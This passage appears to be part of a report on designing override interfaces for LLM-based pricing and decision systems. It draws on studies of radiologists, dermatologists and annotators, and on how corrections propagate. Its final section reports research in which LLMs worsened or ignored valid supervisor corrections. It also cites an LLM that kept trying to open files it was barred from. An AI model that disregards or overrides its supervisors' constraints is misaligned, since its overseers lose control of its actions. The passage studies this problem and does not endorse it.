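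Designers also have to define what a refusal does. If an employee at the simulated bank refuses the gate's decision to decline a payment, the payment should remain undecided. If the refusal automatically approved the payment, the employee could force through the payments that the gate is meant to stop.

Under these conditions, the distinction is a good default for pricing and similar office work. Operators can refuse a bad quote at little risk, and they can't do much damage by mistake because they can't force an invalid price. But the company will sometimes block a correct case, so it also needs a safe way to lift the block.

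### How to lift a wrong block

Somebody first has to find out whether the facts, the rule or neither is at fault, because each calls for a different remedy.

If the facts are wrong, the operator should correct them and let the system repeat the check. At the simulated bank, an employee who adds the missing documents raises the completeness score above 0.15, and the gate no longer defers the case. Manna and colleagues apply this principle throughout their system. The same gate rechecks the result whether a stored rule, an LLM or a person chose the repair, so nobody has to switch the gate off.

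People may change a correct fact to get past the gate. Prescribers could override the drug alert without involving a pharmacist by entering one particular reason. They did this for only seven alerts, but a busier or less careful group might have learned to enter that reason whenever the alert appeared. The boat company can reduce this risk by requiring the operator to mark the passage in the agent's message that supports a new group size.

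Changing a case to fit a limit can also create a new error. In May 2018, a Citigroup desk wanted to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same price to transfer a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and got one of them through in time. As a result, the firm bought two million shares with no price limit and no matching sale, which moved the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. An operator who works on a blocked case therefore needs to see everything connected to it.

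If the rule is wrong, the company should change it for all cases, or operators will keep having to work around it. In IRIS, a person's answer to a failed check automatically becomes a rule for later failures of the same kind. This saves work, and the gates still check each result. But no gate at the boat company can check whether a group deserved a discount, so one operator's hasty decision could cause the same wrong price for months. A new rule there should take effect only after software has tested it on past bookings and a manager has then approved it.

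A temporary change to a rule needs an end date. Early in the COVID pandemic, when markets were unusually volatile, Citigroup raised the level at which one of its controls suspended live orders. The FCA found that the firm failed to review whether the new level was effective. Citigroup still had not reset the control more than two years later, when the trader made the $444 billion mistake.

When the facts and the rule are both right but the case is an exception, a second person can approve it. A hard block allows this, because the PRA defines it as a block that an individual trader cannot override. After the 2018 loss, Citigroup told the regulator that traders would need a senior desk head's approval to place an order without a price limit. A separate support desk could also release orders that the firm's controls had suspended.

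The second person has to be available and paying attention. On the day of the 2022 error, that support desk was on leave and had handed its work to another team, which did not act on 284 alerts about the order. If nobody answers a request for approval, the case should stay blocked.

The second person should also look at the original evidence. If two people each notice 65% of errors and work independently, together they miss only about 12%. But if the manager sees only the operator's summary, "group discount, agreed with agent", the manager will probably miss whatever the operator missed.

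Some cases cannot wait for a corrected rule or a second person. Suppose the boat company's tariff expired at midnight, the new one has not been published yet, and 42 passengers are at the pier ten minutes before departure. The system is right to block an expired tariff, but turning the group away would be a poor result.

An emergency route could let the operator charge yesterday's price for this one booking, without letting them type in a price. The system would log the reason and send the booking to a manager the next morning, and the company would refund any overcharge. The block would still apply to all other bookings.

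The screen that announces a block should also show the emergency route, with instructions for every situation when operators may need it. The route has to be fast enough to prevent the harm, so a phone line that nobody answers at weekends is not enough for urgent treatment.

The company can also use the log to find faulty blocks. If operators use the emergency route 40 times in a month and the manager agrees with them in 38 cases, the company should change the rule. If the manager agrees in only five, it is probably the case that the rule is sound and operators are using the emergency route because it is convenient.

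## How should the interface present alternatives and evidence?

An operator who wants to override a path has to see the path the system chose, the paths it rejected, and the condition that decided between them. Suppose the travel agent writes "Boat trip on the 24th, 42 people", the LLM records 24 passengers, and the system quotes 1,680 yuan.

A screen that displays only "70 yuan per person" gives the operator nothing to check. Adding the tariff's other two prices helps a little, but the operator still can't tell why the system chose 70 yuan. The most useful line would be "Group size 24 is between 20 and 39. From 40 people, the price is 60 yuan." It shows the group size behind the choice, so an operator who remembers a bigger group will correct that number instead of only switching to another price.

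Software can write this line whenever the condition is a number. For a prose condition such as "school groups with accompanying staff", only the LLM can explain the choice, and its explanation may not match how it reached its answer. A safer design shows the wording of the condition next to the passage in the message that the LLM relied on, so the operator can compare them. The tourism system could do this because its LLM returns pointers to the passages of the order that support the chosen path. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether the pointers help operators find errors.

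### Lists of alternatives

An experiment with radiologists shows that a list of alternatives can backfire. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a bare answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

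| | Bare answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first item, for the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points | 5.0 (not significant) | 2.5 (not significant) | 12.2 |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed GPT-4 when both were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

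The gap between 80% and 30% is large, but it rests on very few cases. Each format had 20 cases, and the accuracy figures imply that the first item on the list was wrong in seven, the bare answer in five and the step-by-step answer in four. These were not all the same cases, so if the list's mistakes happened to be the most believable, they would have misled more people in any format. Radiologists were counted as having "followed" GPT-4 whenever their diagnosis matched its own, which includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones make fewer and different errors.

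Step-by-step reasoning kept its accuracy advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4 was right. The advantage was no longer significant when the team kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists with the ranked list scored highest, at 95.8%. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and scores that high suggest GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them, so we can learn little from this subset about what people do with wrong advice.

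Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the LLM's errors. Their figures show this benefit only relative to the list, since radiologists followed wrong answers just as rarely when the LLM gave only an answer. A paragraph of LLM reasoning on a pricing screen would take time to read, and this experiment gives no reason to expect that it would expose more wrong prices than showing the price alone.

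Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list misled physicians because five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so physicians stop considering others. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases the right diagnosis was on the list, but not at the top. The ranking may also have drawn physicians to the first item. The experiment had no unranked list, so it can't separate the two effects.

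The boat company can partly avoid both problems. Its tariff has only three branches, so the screen can show them all, in the tariff's order instead of the LLM's order of likelihood. A longer list that has been shortened needs a note about what was left out. If software has removed the branch for 40 or more people because the recorded group size is 24, the screen should show that reason and let the operator open the hidden branch, so that a misread group size doesn't also hide the evidence against it.

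If a product has 20 branches, the operator could choose in stages, for example first by type of customer and then by group size. Each stage would show a short list, and the conditions would stay visible.

Every list also needs a "none of these" button. It should let the operator correct a fact, ask the agent for evidence or escalate, rather than open an empty field for a price. But the button won't make operators doubt the list. The radiologists could type any diagnosis they liked, and most of those with the ranked list still gave GPT-4's wrong answer.

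### Should the system preselect an answer?

If a branch is already selected when an operator opens a case, the operator sees the system's suggestion before thinking about the case. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, studied this situation with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots, who used three versions of a flight-planning tool. An early recommendation influenced how participants assessed the situation as well as how they evaluated the alternatives.

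The effect on how people evaluated alternatives is a problem for override design. It suggests that listing the other branches won't offset the influence of a preselected one, because operators may already be judging those branches in light of the suggestion. The tool was not an LLM, and the study is almost 30 years old, but its participants were professionals working on a task from their own field.

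Delaying the suggestion is not clearly better. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice did no better than the others. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when shown before physicians had formed their own hypotheses, but hardly helped afterward. These findings are compatible with those on flight planning. If early suggestions have more influence, they will increase both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice.

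The interface should therefore preselect a branch only when the choice is reliable enough. If the condition is a number that an operator has already checked, software can select the branch with almost no risk. If the condition is written in prose, or a discount depends on a document that nobody has attached, the screen could leave every branch unselected so that the operator has to pick one. This adds a few seconds per case. A company can use its own records to find which conditions the LLM gets wrong often enough to justify the delay.

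### Links to the source text

A link from an output to its source is meant to help the operator check the output, but it can also make a wrong output more convincing. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues found signs of both. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM's help, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved while one got worse.

Before making a final decision, each physician rated whether each source supported the LLM's answer. The table below divides the cases by whether the physician thought at least one source supported the answer.

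| | At least one source seemed to support the LLM | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, LLM right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, LLM wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25, even with such small numbers. But the physicians, not the researchers, judged which sources looked supportive, and they did so after seeing the LLM's answer, so the ratings could reflect doubts they already had. A physician who has only half guessed the right answer may read a vague passage as support for the LLM and then switch, while one who knows the subject well may recognize that the passage offers little support and keep the right answer. In both cases the physician's knowledge would explain the rating and the decision,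 and removing the source might not have changed the decision.

Also, no group saw the LLM's answers without sources. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the question by pairing right and wrong answers with sources that prove the answer, only match its topic or contradict it, and with no source. They cite a study in which citations, even random ones, raised people's trust in LLM answers. This suggests a real effect, though the study measured non-experts' stated trust rather than professionals' decisions.

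The links are still worth keeping, because the physicians' ratings of the sources helped indicate whether the LLM was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters saw support in at least one source, and on 65.8% when they didn't. But a source can be about the right subject without establishing the answer.

The agency contract is an example. If the LLM wrongly applies it, the screen can link the price of 55 yuan to a contract that names the agency, and the agency's name will also be in the message. Everything matches, but the contract covers only the bookings it names, and this booking is not among them. A better display would list what the contract requires and what the system found for each requirement:

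- Agency named in the contract: yes, with a link to the message.
- Booking named in the contract: not found.

A careful operator would stop at the second line but might be reassured by a link to the contract alone. Chanda and colleagues similarly recommend testing designs that show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

Highlighting can mislead in the same way. If the screen highlights only the passage the LLM used, the operator sees "24th" in yellow and may not read on to "42 people". In the dermatology study, an LLM highlighted relevant sentences without being told which answer the system had chosen, so the highlighting could not favour that answer. The boat company could highlight every number in the message, or every passage relevant to any of the branches.

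### How much work should a correction take?

Operators may also let an error pass because correcting it is more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked whether an AI had picked out the right greenhouse gas emissions figure from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type the right one.

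Each person saw ten tables, and only the last seven counted. Four of those had a wrong suggestion and three had a correct one. The people who had to type made significantly fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions but also changed fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared in a model that also accounted for participants' characteristics and time spent. Beck and colleagues say participants had a weak tendency to leave errors unreported to avoid work.

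Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference. It was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate 10%, so it may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, so early errors did not make people more careful.

A simple calculation shows why extra work would reduce both kinds of change. Let *q* be the operator's own estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, and *L* what the operator feels is at stake, whether the change repairs an error or spoils a correct output. Let *c* be the extra effort of correcting compared with accepting, in the same units as *L*. The operator should make the change when

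qL − (1 − q)L > c, which means q > ½ + c/(2L).

If correcting takes no extra effort, the operator changes anything that is more likely wrong than right. If the extra effort is worth a fifth of what is at stake, the operator has to be more than 60% sure that something is wrong before changing it, and if it is worth four-fifths, more than 90% sure. Operators rarely bear the loss from a wrong price, so *L* may be small for them and even a little typing could matter. The formula also implies that a bonus should encourage corrections by raising *L*. The experiment did not find this effect, so the formula is more useful as an aid to thinking than as a prediction.

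One possible design rule is that correcting an output should take as much effort as accepting it. Designers can make correction easier, for instance by letting the operator pick another branch with one click, or they can make acceptance harder. If the LLM has read a group size of 24 from an agent's message, the screen can ask the operator to click the group size in the message instead of asking "Is 24 right?" The operator then makes the same click whether the LLM's figure was right or wrong.

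Beck and colleagues suggest instead that one group of people judge the outputs and another correct those the first has flagged. That could work where a correction takes ten minutes of research, but handing a case to a colleague to fix a misread group size would take longer than fixing it directly.

### Are written reasons an exception?

Many companies ask operators to justify an override in writing, which breaks the rule if accepting the output requires no justification. The companies have good reason to ask, because the explanations help them find faulty rules, and having to write one may stop an operator from making a careless change. Beck and colleagues mention loan officers who must document why they reject an AI's recommendation, but leave open whether these officers behave like the people in the experiment.

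The experiment's results could even support requiring reasons. Accuracy did not fall even though wrong suggestions outnumbered correct ones by four to three, so the drop in the share of correct suggestions that people changed must have been at least a third larger than the rise in the share of errors they missed. In the tourism system, only about 15% of prices failed to match the log, so correct prices are far more common than wrong ones, and the same shifts in behaviour would improve accuracy.

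However, the same shifts are unlikely with trained operators. People recruited online for an unfamiliar task probably change many correct answers, so discouraging changes can improve their accuracy a lot. If 15% of prices are wrong and operators change only 2% of the correct ones, preventing all of those changes would improve accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A 12-point fall in the share of errors they detect would cancel that gain. A company should therefore start by making accepting and overriding take equal effort, and make overrides harder only if its tests show that operators often change correct prices.

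If written reasons are needed, the interface can require them based on the result rather than on whether the operator overrode the system. For example, it could require a reason for any quote more than 500 yuan below the standard tariff, whether the system or the operator chose the price. Operators then explain the large discounts and have no incentive to agree with the system just to avoid typing. For ordinary corrections, picking a reason from a short list takes less effort than writing one.

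The earlier suggestion was that an operator who changes the group size to get past a block should mark the passage that supports the new figure. This too fits the rule only if operators who accept the LLM's figure must also mark a passage.

### One screen for 42 passengers

In the annotation experiment, the type of error affected correction rates much more than the extra typing did. Participants corrected 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's definitions. The definitions were at the bottom of every screen. The study did not test other positions, but the result suggests that having the definitions somewhere on the page is not enough. The screen below shows each condition next to the fact it applies to.

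The operator first sees the agent's message and the facts, but not the price. To enter the group size, the operator clicks "42" in the message. The software compares this with the LLM's figure of 24 and displays both for the operator to choose the right one. Once the operator confirms 42, the branches and the total appear. (The next section covers how the system should recalculate them.) An operator who carelessly clicks "24th" can still notice the mistake on the next line, which will be "24 is between 20 and 39. From 40 people, the price is 60 yuan."

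| Element | What the operator sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The agent's full text, with "24th" and "42" both highlighted | Judgement. The dermatology study used neutral highlighting but did not compare it with other kinds |
| Group size | A request to click the number in the message | Some evidence that extra work discourages corrections. The click itself is untested |
| Order of steps | Facts before branches and price | Indirect evidence from flight planning that early recommendations affect people's assessment |
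| Rule set | "Standard tariff. Agency contract not applied: it does not name this booking" | Judgement, prompted by the association between apparent support and accepting wrong answers |
| Branches | All three, in the tariff's order, with "40 or more" selected | Some evidence against ranked lists, from few wrong cases. The fixed order and the preselection are judgement |
| Deciding condition | "42 is at least 40. Below 40 people, the price is 70 yuan" | Judgement, with weak support from the errors that annotators missed |
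| Total | 42 × 60 = 2,520 yuan | Judgement |
| Buttons | One click to confirm, one click to choose another branch | Evidence from a large randomised experiment, but the effect was small |
| "None of these" | Correct a fact, ask the agent or escalate | Judgement |

The screen shows no confidence score. Chanda and colleagues expect such scores to work like citations, in that a high score could persuade operators to stop checking even if the score is inaccurate. Leaving scores out is also a judgement, and a company whose scores have proved reliable might include them.

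Most of the table is based on judgement, so the company should test the screen before relying on it. Operators' opinions of the screen can't replace that test. In an internal survey at the tourism enterprise, 96.9% of respondents reported better communication and efficiency and 76.9% gave positive feedback on usability, but neither figure measures whether they catch wrong prices. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, even though their results differed between formats.

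A better test is to plant the same kinds of known errors in cases on the old and new screens and compare how many the operators correct. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 80% of errors corrected, the company would need about 140 planted errors on each screen. At the tourism enterprise's volume, that would mean planting an error in one screenshot order in 14 for six months, often enough to make operators unusually alert. A company of that size should therefore test a complete redesign, which might make a large difference, before it tests the position of a single button.

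## What must happen after an operator corrects an input or switches the rule set?

When an operator changes the group size from 24 to 42, the system has to recalculate everything that depended on the old number. This recalculation, or propagation, is easy to leave incomplete. If the system updates the total but still uses the per-person price from the branch for 24 people, it quotes 42 × 70 = 2,940 yuan instead of 42 × 60 = 2,520 yuan.

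### How propagation works

Propagation takes four steps.

1. Record what each result depended on. The system does this when it first works out the price.
2. Mark results as out of date. This covers every result that used the old value, and every result that used one of those results.
3. Rerun the marked steps in order, so that none of them uses an old value.
4. Show the operator what changed and what stayed the same.

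| Result | Depends on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set | Agency, date | Standard tariff | Unchanged |
| Branch | Rule set, group size | 20 to 39 people | 40 or more |
| Unit price | Branch | 70 yuan | 60 yuan |
| Total | Group size, unit price | 1,680 yuan | 2,520 yuan |

The total depends on the group size both directly and through the branch. A system that records only the direct link will quote 2,940 yuan. The system should also record the list of available branches, since software may have hidden the right one because of the number 24.

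*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) describes how software can do the marking. The software gives each step an identifier calculated from its definition, its inputs and the identifiers of the steps it depends on. A new group size changes the identifier of the branch choice, which changes the identifier of the total. The choice of tariff keeps its identifier, so the system can reuse its stored result.

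Redoing only the steps that a correction affects saves time. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that turns a written request into criteria for selecting patients. Across 126 corrections, a version that updated only the affected criteria was about as accurate as one that rebuilt them all (77.0% against 76.4%). It was 44% faster when the correction arrived while the system was working and 65% faster when it arrived afterwards, though only 15 corrections came afterwards. Both versions relied on a small LLM to interpret each correction, a source of error that an operator avoids by changing a number in a form.

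Recalculating the price does not undo actions the company has already taken outside the software, such as sending the quote for 1,680 yuan and reserving 24 seats. The system should list the actions that used the old value so that somebody can replace the quote and reserve 18 more seats. It should also cancel any earlier confirmation, because the operator confirmed a different total.

### When a rerun changes something else

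An LLM may give a different answer when it runs again. Suppose the tariff has a branch for "school groups with accompanying staff", and the LLM has already decided that this group isn't one. If the system sends the whole booking back to the LLM after the group size changes, the LLM may reverse that decision even though nothing relevant to it has changed.

Rosen and Rosen saw something similar when they updated policy memos. In one task, the new information was irrelevant to the memo. Their system reused the stored version, so the memo was guaranteed to stay the same. Systems that used an LLM for the update rewrote the memo and often added unrelated material. In another task, they changed a document on which the memo relied. Every system included the change in the final memo, but only theirs kept all the supporting documents consistent with it. An operator who read only the final memo would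 have missed this difference. These were only two tasks, and Rosen and Rosen were testing their own design.

A model may rewrite a lot when asked to make a correction. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a model asked to repair insecure code changed a median of 113 tokens (short pieces of text) on one benchmark, while a method that edited only the faulty parts changed 12. The extra changes may have been correct, but someone would have had to check them.

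*Confining Nondeterminism* (2026) describes a design for AI research systems in which the LLM only proposes an edit, and software applies it and recalculates the steps that depend on it. At the boat company, the operator makes the edit, so the LLM needs to run again only if a prose condition depends on the corrected fact. If the LLM gives a different answer to a question whose facts haven't changed, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the operator should see both.

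### When overrides conflict

An override can become wrong when the facts change. Suppose the LLM read the group size of 42 correctly but picked the branch for 20 to 39 people, and the operator moved the booking to "40 or more". The next day, the agent writes that five people have dropped out. The price should now be 37 × 70 = 2,590 yuan. If the system keeps the operator's override, it will quote 37 × 60 = 2,220 yuan, 370 yuan too low. But if it discards all overrides whenever any fact changes, operators will have to repeat corrections that were still right.

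The system can avoid both problems by treating the override like any other result and recording the facts it depends on. A change of departure time then leaves this override in place. If the group size changes to 37, the software retests the condition, finds that the group is smaller than 40, drops the override, and notifies the operator. If the condition is written in prose, the software can't test it and should ask the operator to confirm or withdraw the override.

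The three types of override have a natural order because corrected facts determine which rule sets apply, and the rule set determines which paths exist. A path override made under the agency contract can't carry over to the standard tariff, because that path isn't in the tariff.

Two operators working on the same booking create another conflict. Chen and colleagues queue corrections and interpret each one only after applying the previous one, which stops the system from working with outdated facts. However, the second operator may already have decided what to enter based on an outdated screen. Suppose Li corrects the group size from 24 to 42. Meanwhile Wang, whose screen still shows 24, hears that two more people are coming and enters 26. The queue applies 42 and then 26, and the system quotes 26 × 70 = 1,820 yuan. The right price for 44 people is 2,640 yuan.

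The system should therefore store which version of the booking each operator was looking at. When Wang saves 26, it can report that Li has changed 24 to 42 and ask for the number again. It should do the same if Wang tries to confirm a total that Li's correction has replaced. Edits to unrelated facts, such as a phone number, can go through without a question.

### Correcting the cause or patching the result

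Correcting the group size, rather than only the total, prevents later errors. If the screen allowed an operator to type 2,520 over the wrong total, the quote would be right, but the booking would still list 24 passengers. If the agent later added museum tickets at 30 yuan each, the system would charge 720 yuan for them instead of 1,260.

Correcting the cause of an error works only if the later steps use the corrected value properly. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which first identify features that people can name, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then use those features to make a prediction, such as the bird's species. A person can correct a feature and have the model predict again.

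*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced these models. In a test on knee X-rays, correcting two features reduced the typical error in predicted arthritis severity from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, the corrections came from the dataset's labels, so they were always right, and no person had to notice an error.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 705 people in two studies. One asked participants whether emails were fraudulent, and the other asked them to tell two species of sparrow apart. The AI was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

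| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the AI's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with its answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy when people could also change the features | 83% | 83% |
| Share of wrong features that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Share of right features that people changed | 9% | 5% |

Letting people change features added almost no benefit over just showing them the features. People left at least two-thirds of the wrong features uncorrected, and more than a third of those who could make changes never did. In the sparrow study, participants got 88% right when they changed at least one feature and 79% when they changed none. But they chose when to make changes, and may have done so on images they found easier to judge. The email study showed no such difference, perhaps because "time pressure" in an email is harder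 to identify than a striped chest. In this respect, a group size is more like a striped chest than like time pressure.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington et al., 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 12 people who had expertise in dermatology. Those who changed features diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, against 78.0% for those who didn't. The group was too small to detect a modest benefit. Their changes often made the features more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the features differently than a person would. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Those who changed features agreed with the model more often, but their play was not significantly more accurate.

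A published tariff with numerical conditions has no hidden weights, but after a correction, an LLM that matches prose conditions may reread the original message and use the old value again. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a similar fault, in which correcting several features could increase errors because the prediction also drew on other information that had leaked through. The system should therefore give the LLM only the confirmed facts and the passages of the message it needs for the remaining conditions.

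Correcting one error can make the price less accurate if another remains. Suppose the LLM reads 42 as 46 and also applies the agency contract by mistake. It quotes 46 × 55 = 2,530 yuan, which is 10 yuan too high. If an operator corrects only the group size, the price becomes 42 × 55 = 2,310 yuan, which is 210 yuan too low. The operator still has to correct the rule set. This is another reason to show every fact behind the new total, including those that stayed the same.

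Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, explain how to measure such effects. They split the effect of corrections into harm and useful gain:

error after corrections = error before + harm − useful gain

A model that ignored every correction would cause no harm, but it would be useless to an operator. Models that assess breast ultrasound images showed a milder form of this problem. One training method reduced harm compared with another, but it reduced useful gain by even more in all 21 comparisons.

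### Which fact to check first

An operator with 40 orders can't check every fact in each one. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) considers directing people to the features whose values most affect the prediction. For a pricing system, a rough formula would be:

priority = chance that the fact is wrong × change in price if it is ÷ time to check it

Suppose the group size is wrong in 5% of bookings, an error changes the price by 800 yuan on average, and a check takes five seconds. Checking the group size then finds an average of 8 yuan of error per second. If the choice of contract is wrong in 10% of bookings, changes the price by 210 yuan on average when wrong, and takes a minute to check, the figure is 0.35 yuan per second. The operator should therefore check the group size first. This calculation covers only errors in the price, though, and a wrong date may send 42 people to the pier on the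 wrong day without changing the price.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, in simulations, ordering corrections by how informative each feature was reduced the number needed about tenfold. But a fixed score for each feature can be a poor guide. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a simple linear ranking did worse than choosing features at random, while a method that accounted for combinations of features did better.

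Under the tariff, the effect of a one-passenger error depends on the passenger count. Misreading 43 passengers as 42 changes the price by 60 yuan, but misreading 40 as 39 changes it by 330, from 2,400 to 2,730, because it also moves the booking to a different branch of the tariff. The system should therefore calculate the priority separately for each booking and recalculate it after each correction.

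It also helps to start by correcting the facts that other facts depend on. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting such facts improved the dependent ones with fewer corrections, because the model updated everything that followed from them. For example, an operator who corrects the agency's name may not need to switch the rule set by hand.

An operator's corrections can also be wrong. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that even slight mistakes in the corrections did marked damage when the model had learned from unreliable labels. The system should apply any check it uses on the LLM's facts to the operator's facts as well.

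### Switching to another rule set

After a rule-set override, the system must redo most of the steps it redoes after an input correction. When the operator switches the 42-person booking from the agency contract to the standard tariff, the system keeps the facts, discards the path through the contract, chooses a path through the tariff and recalculates the total. The price rises from 2,310 to 2,520 yuan. The new rule set may also require facts that the old one didn't, such as the passengers' ages, which the system has to extract before it can choose a path.

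The operator should see only rule sets that could decide the case. Zhang and colleagues filter theirs by customer, date and status, so a draft or withdrawn policy never reaches the price screen. Their date filter keeps any policy whose period of validity overlaps with the dates of the order, so a trip from 29 September to 2 October could match both a summer tariff that ends on 30 September and the autumn tariff that replaces it. If the company prices each day separately, neither tariff is right for the whole trip. The policy itself should state whether the booking date or the travel date counts, and what happens when a trip spans two tariffs.

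Sometimes two rule sets apply to the same case. The attraction in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues charges contracted groups 50 yuan per person and student groups 40, so the price for 42 students who come with a contracted agency could be 2,100 or 1,680 yuan. Liu and colleagues found that human programmers wrote code that identified every price a customer qualified for and chose the best, while the LLM's code tested the rules one after another. In such code, the order of the lines can decide which price is charged, even if nobody chose that order on purpose.

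When rules conflict, a company can apply the more specific one, the newer one, or the one that gives the customer the lowest price. These principles may themselves conflict, for example when a new general tariff follows an older, more specific contract. The safest approach is for each policy to state which others it replaces, so that software can apply the right one. If the policies don't settle which rule applies, the operator should escalate the question instead of choosing.

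### Choosing a rule set for its price

An operator who can switch rule sets can also pick one because of the price it gives. They might apply the agency contract to please a regular customer, or the standard tariff to meet a sales target. Both rule sets are in force, so the price will pass every arithmetic check.

Showing the conditions before the price, as on the screen for 42 passengers, makes this a little harder. To choose the contract, the operator would have to identify the line that names this booking. But experienced operators will know many prices by heart, so this order mainly helps honest operators judge the conditions without starting from the answer they want.

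A manager can learn more from patterns across bookings than from a single switch. If one operator's switches lower the price 18 times out of 20, while colleagues with similar bookings lower it about half the time, a manager should look at the cases. The pattern alone doesn't prove bad intent, because that operator may handle an agency whose discounts the system often misses. A second employee who prices some of the same bookings without seeing the result can help show whether the switches were justified.

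Operators can achieve the same effect by changing a fact. Under the boat tariff, 39 passengers cost 2,730 yuan and 40 cost only 2,400, so entering one extra passenger saves the agent 330 yuan. The company could remove this incentive by capping the price for smaller groups at 2,400 yuan.

### How far an override reaches, and how long it lasts

By default, an override should apply to one case and end when the case closes. If an agent copies last month's booking, the copy should not include any exception a manager granted for the original.

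Some corrections point to errors elsewhere. Suppose an agency's order form puts the number of guides in the field the LLM reads as the number of passengers. When an operator notices this in one booking, 14 others may have the same error. The system can list those 14 and let the operator check each, with the suspect number next to the original form. Changing all 14 at once would be quicker, but it would introduce errors into any that used a different form.

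A correction that should apply to all future cases is a rule change, and it needs permission that an ordinary operator may not have. Temporary instructions, such as "no evening trips while the pier is under repair", fall between a correction to a single case and a rule change, and they need an end date or an event that ends them.

*Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds such limits into the corrections themselves. An LLM assigns jobs to a team of simulated robots, and a human supervisor can issue three types of correction.

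| Type | Example | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Give no more jobs to a robot with a failing battery | The supervisor lifts it or the job it concerns is complete |
| Priority | Treat one job as a medical emergency | The job is complete |
| Strategy | Keep the robots in separate areas | The mission ends or a set number of planning rounds has passed |

Constraints take precedence over priorities, and priorities over strategies. A new correction replaces an older one of the same type about the same robot or job. The supervisor fills in a form, and software rejects it if, for example, the robot's number is missing. The LLM can't add or remove corrections. Software puts the active corrections at the top of every prompt so that they don't get lost among later messages.

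The design assumes a single supervisor. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that several supervisors would need another way to settle conflicts. Under the current rule, Wang's 26 would replace Li's 42 only because it came later.

### Why an LLM can disobey a valid correction

Tran and colleagues tested nine LLMs in eight scenarios, with and without the corrections. The share of jobs completed rose in 18 of the 71 usable comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. The average rose only from 81% to 85%, and almost all of the net gain came from a scenario in which one job was in a sealed room that no robot could reach.

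Some individual scores changed sharply, in both directions. GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.00 to 1.00 when given a strategy of spreading the robots across two zones. In a scenario with five robots and two cargo jobs that each needed at least three of them, ASI1 completed everything without a correction, but fell from 1.00 to 0.00 when given the sound advice to do the jobs one after the other. GPT-4o fell from 1.00 to 0.57 when given a strategy that limited how many robots could use a narrow corridor at once.

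Each result comes from only five runs, and the models are old. The comparison also gives no evidence that structured corrections work better than ordinary messages, because the LLMs in the other condition received no correction.

The losses are still informative, because every correction had passed validation. Validation checks that a correction is complete and in the right format before it enters the prompt. The LLM then reads the correction as text with the rest of the prompt, and may misjudge how it fits with the rest of the task. In Tran and colleagues' procedure, no software compares the LLM's plan with the constraints before the robots act, so they could carry out a plan that violates even a "hard" constraint.

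The wording and position of a correction affect how well it works. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an LLM that kept trying to open files it couldn't reach. An instruction to stop fixed two of four failing cases when it was placed below an older instruction to read a file. It fixed all four when it was moved to the top with a statement that it took priority. But Tran and colleagues already put their corrections at the top in order of precedence, and some models still did worse.

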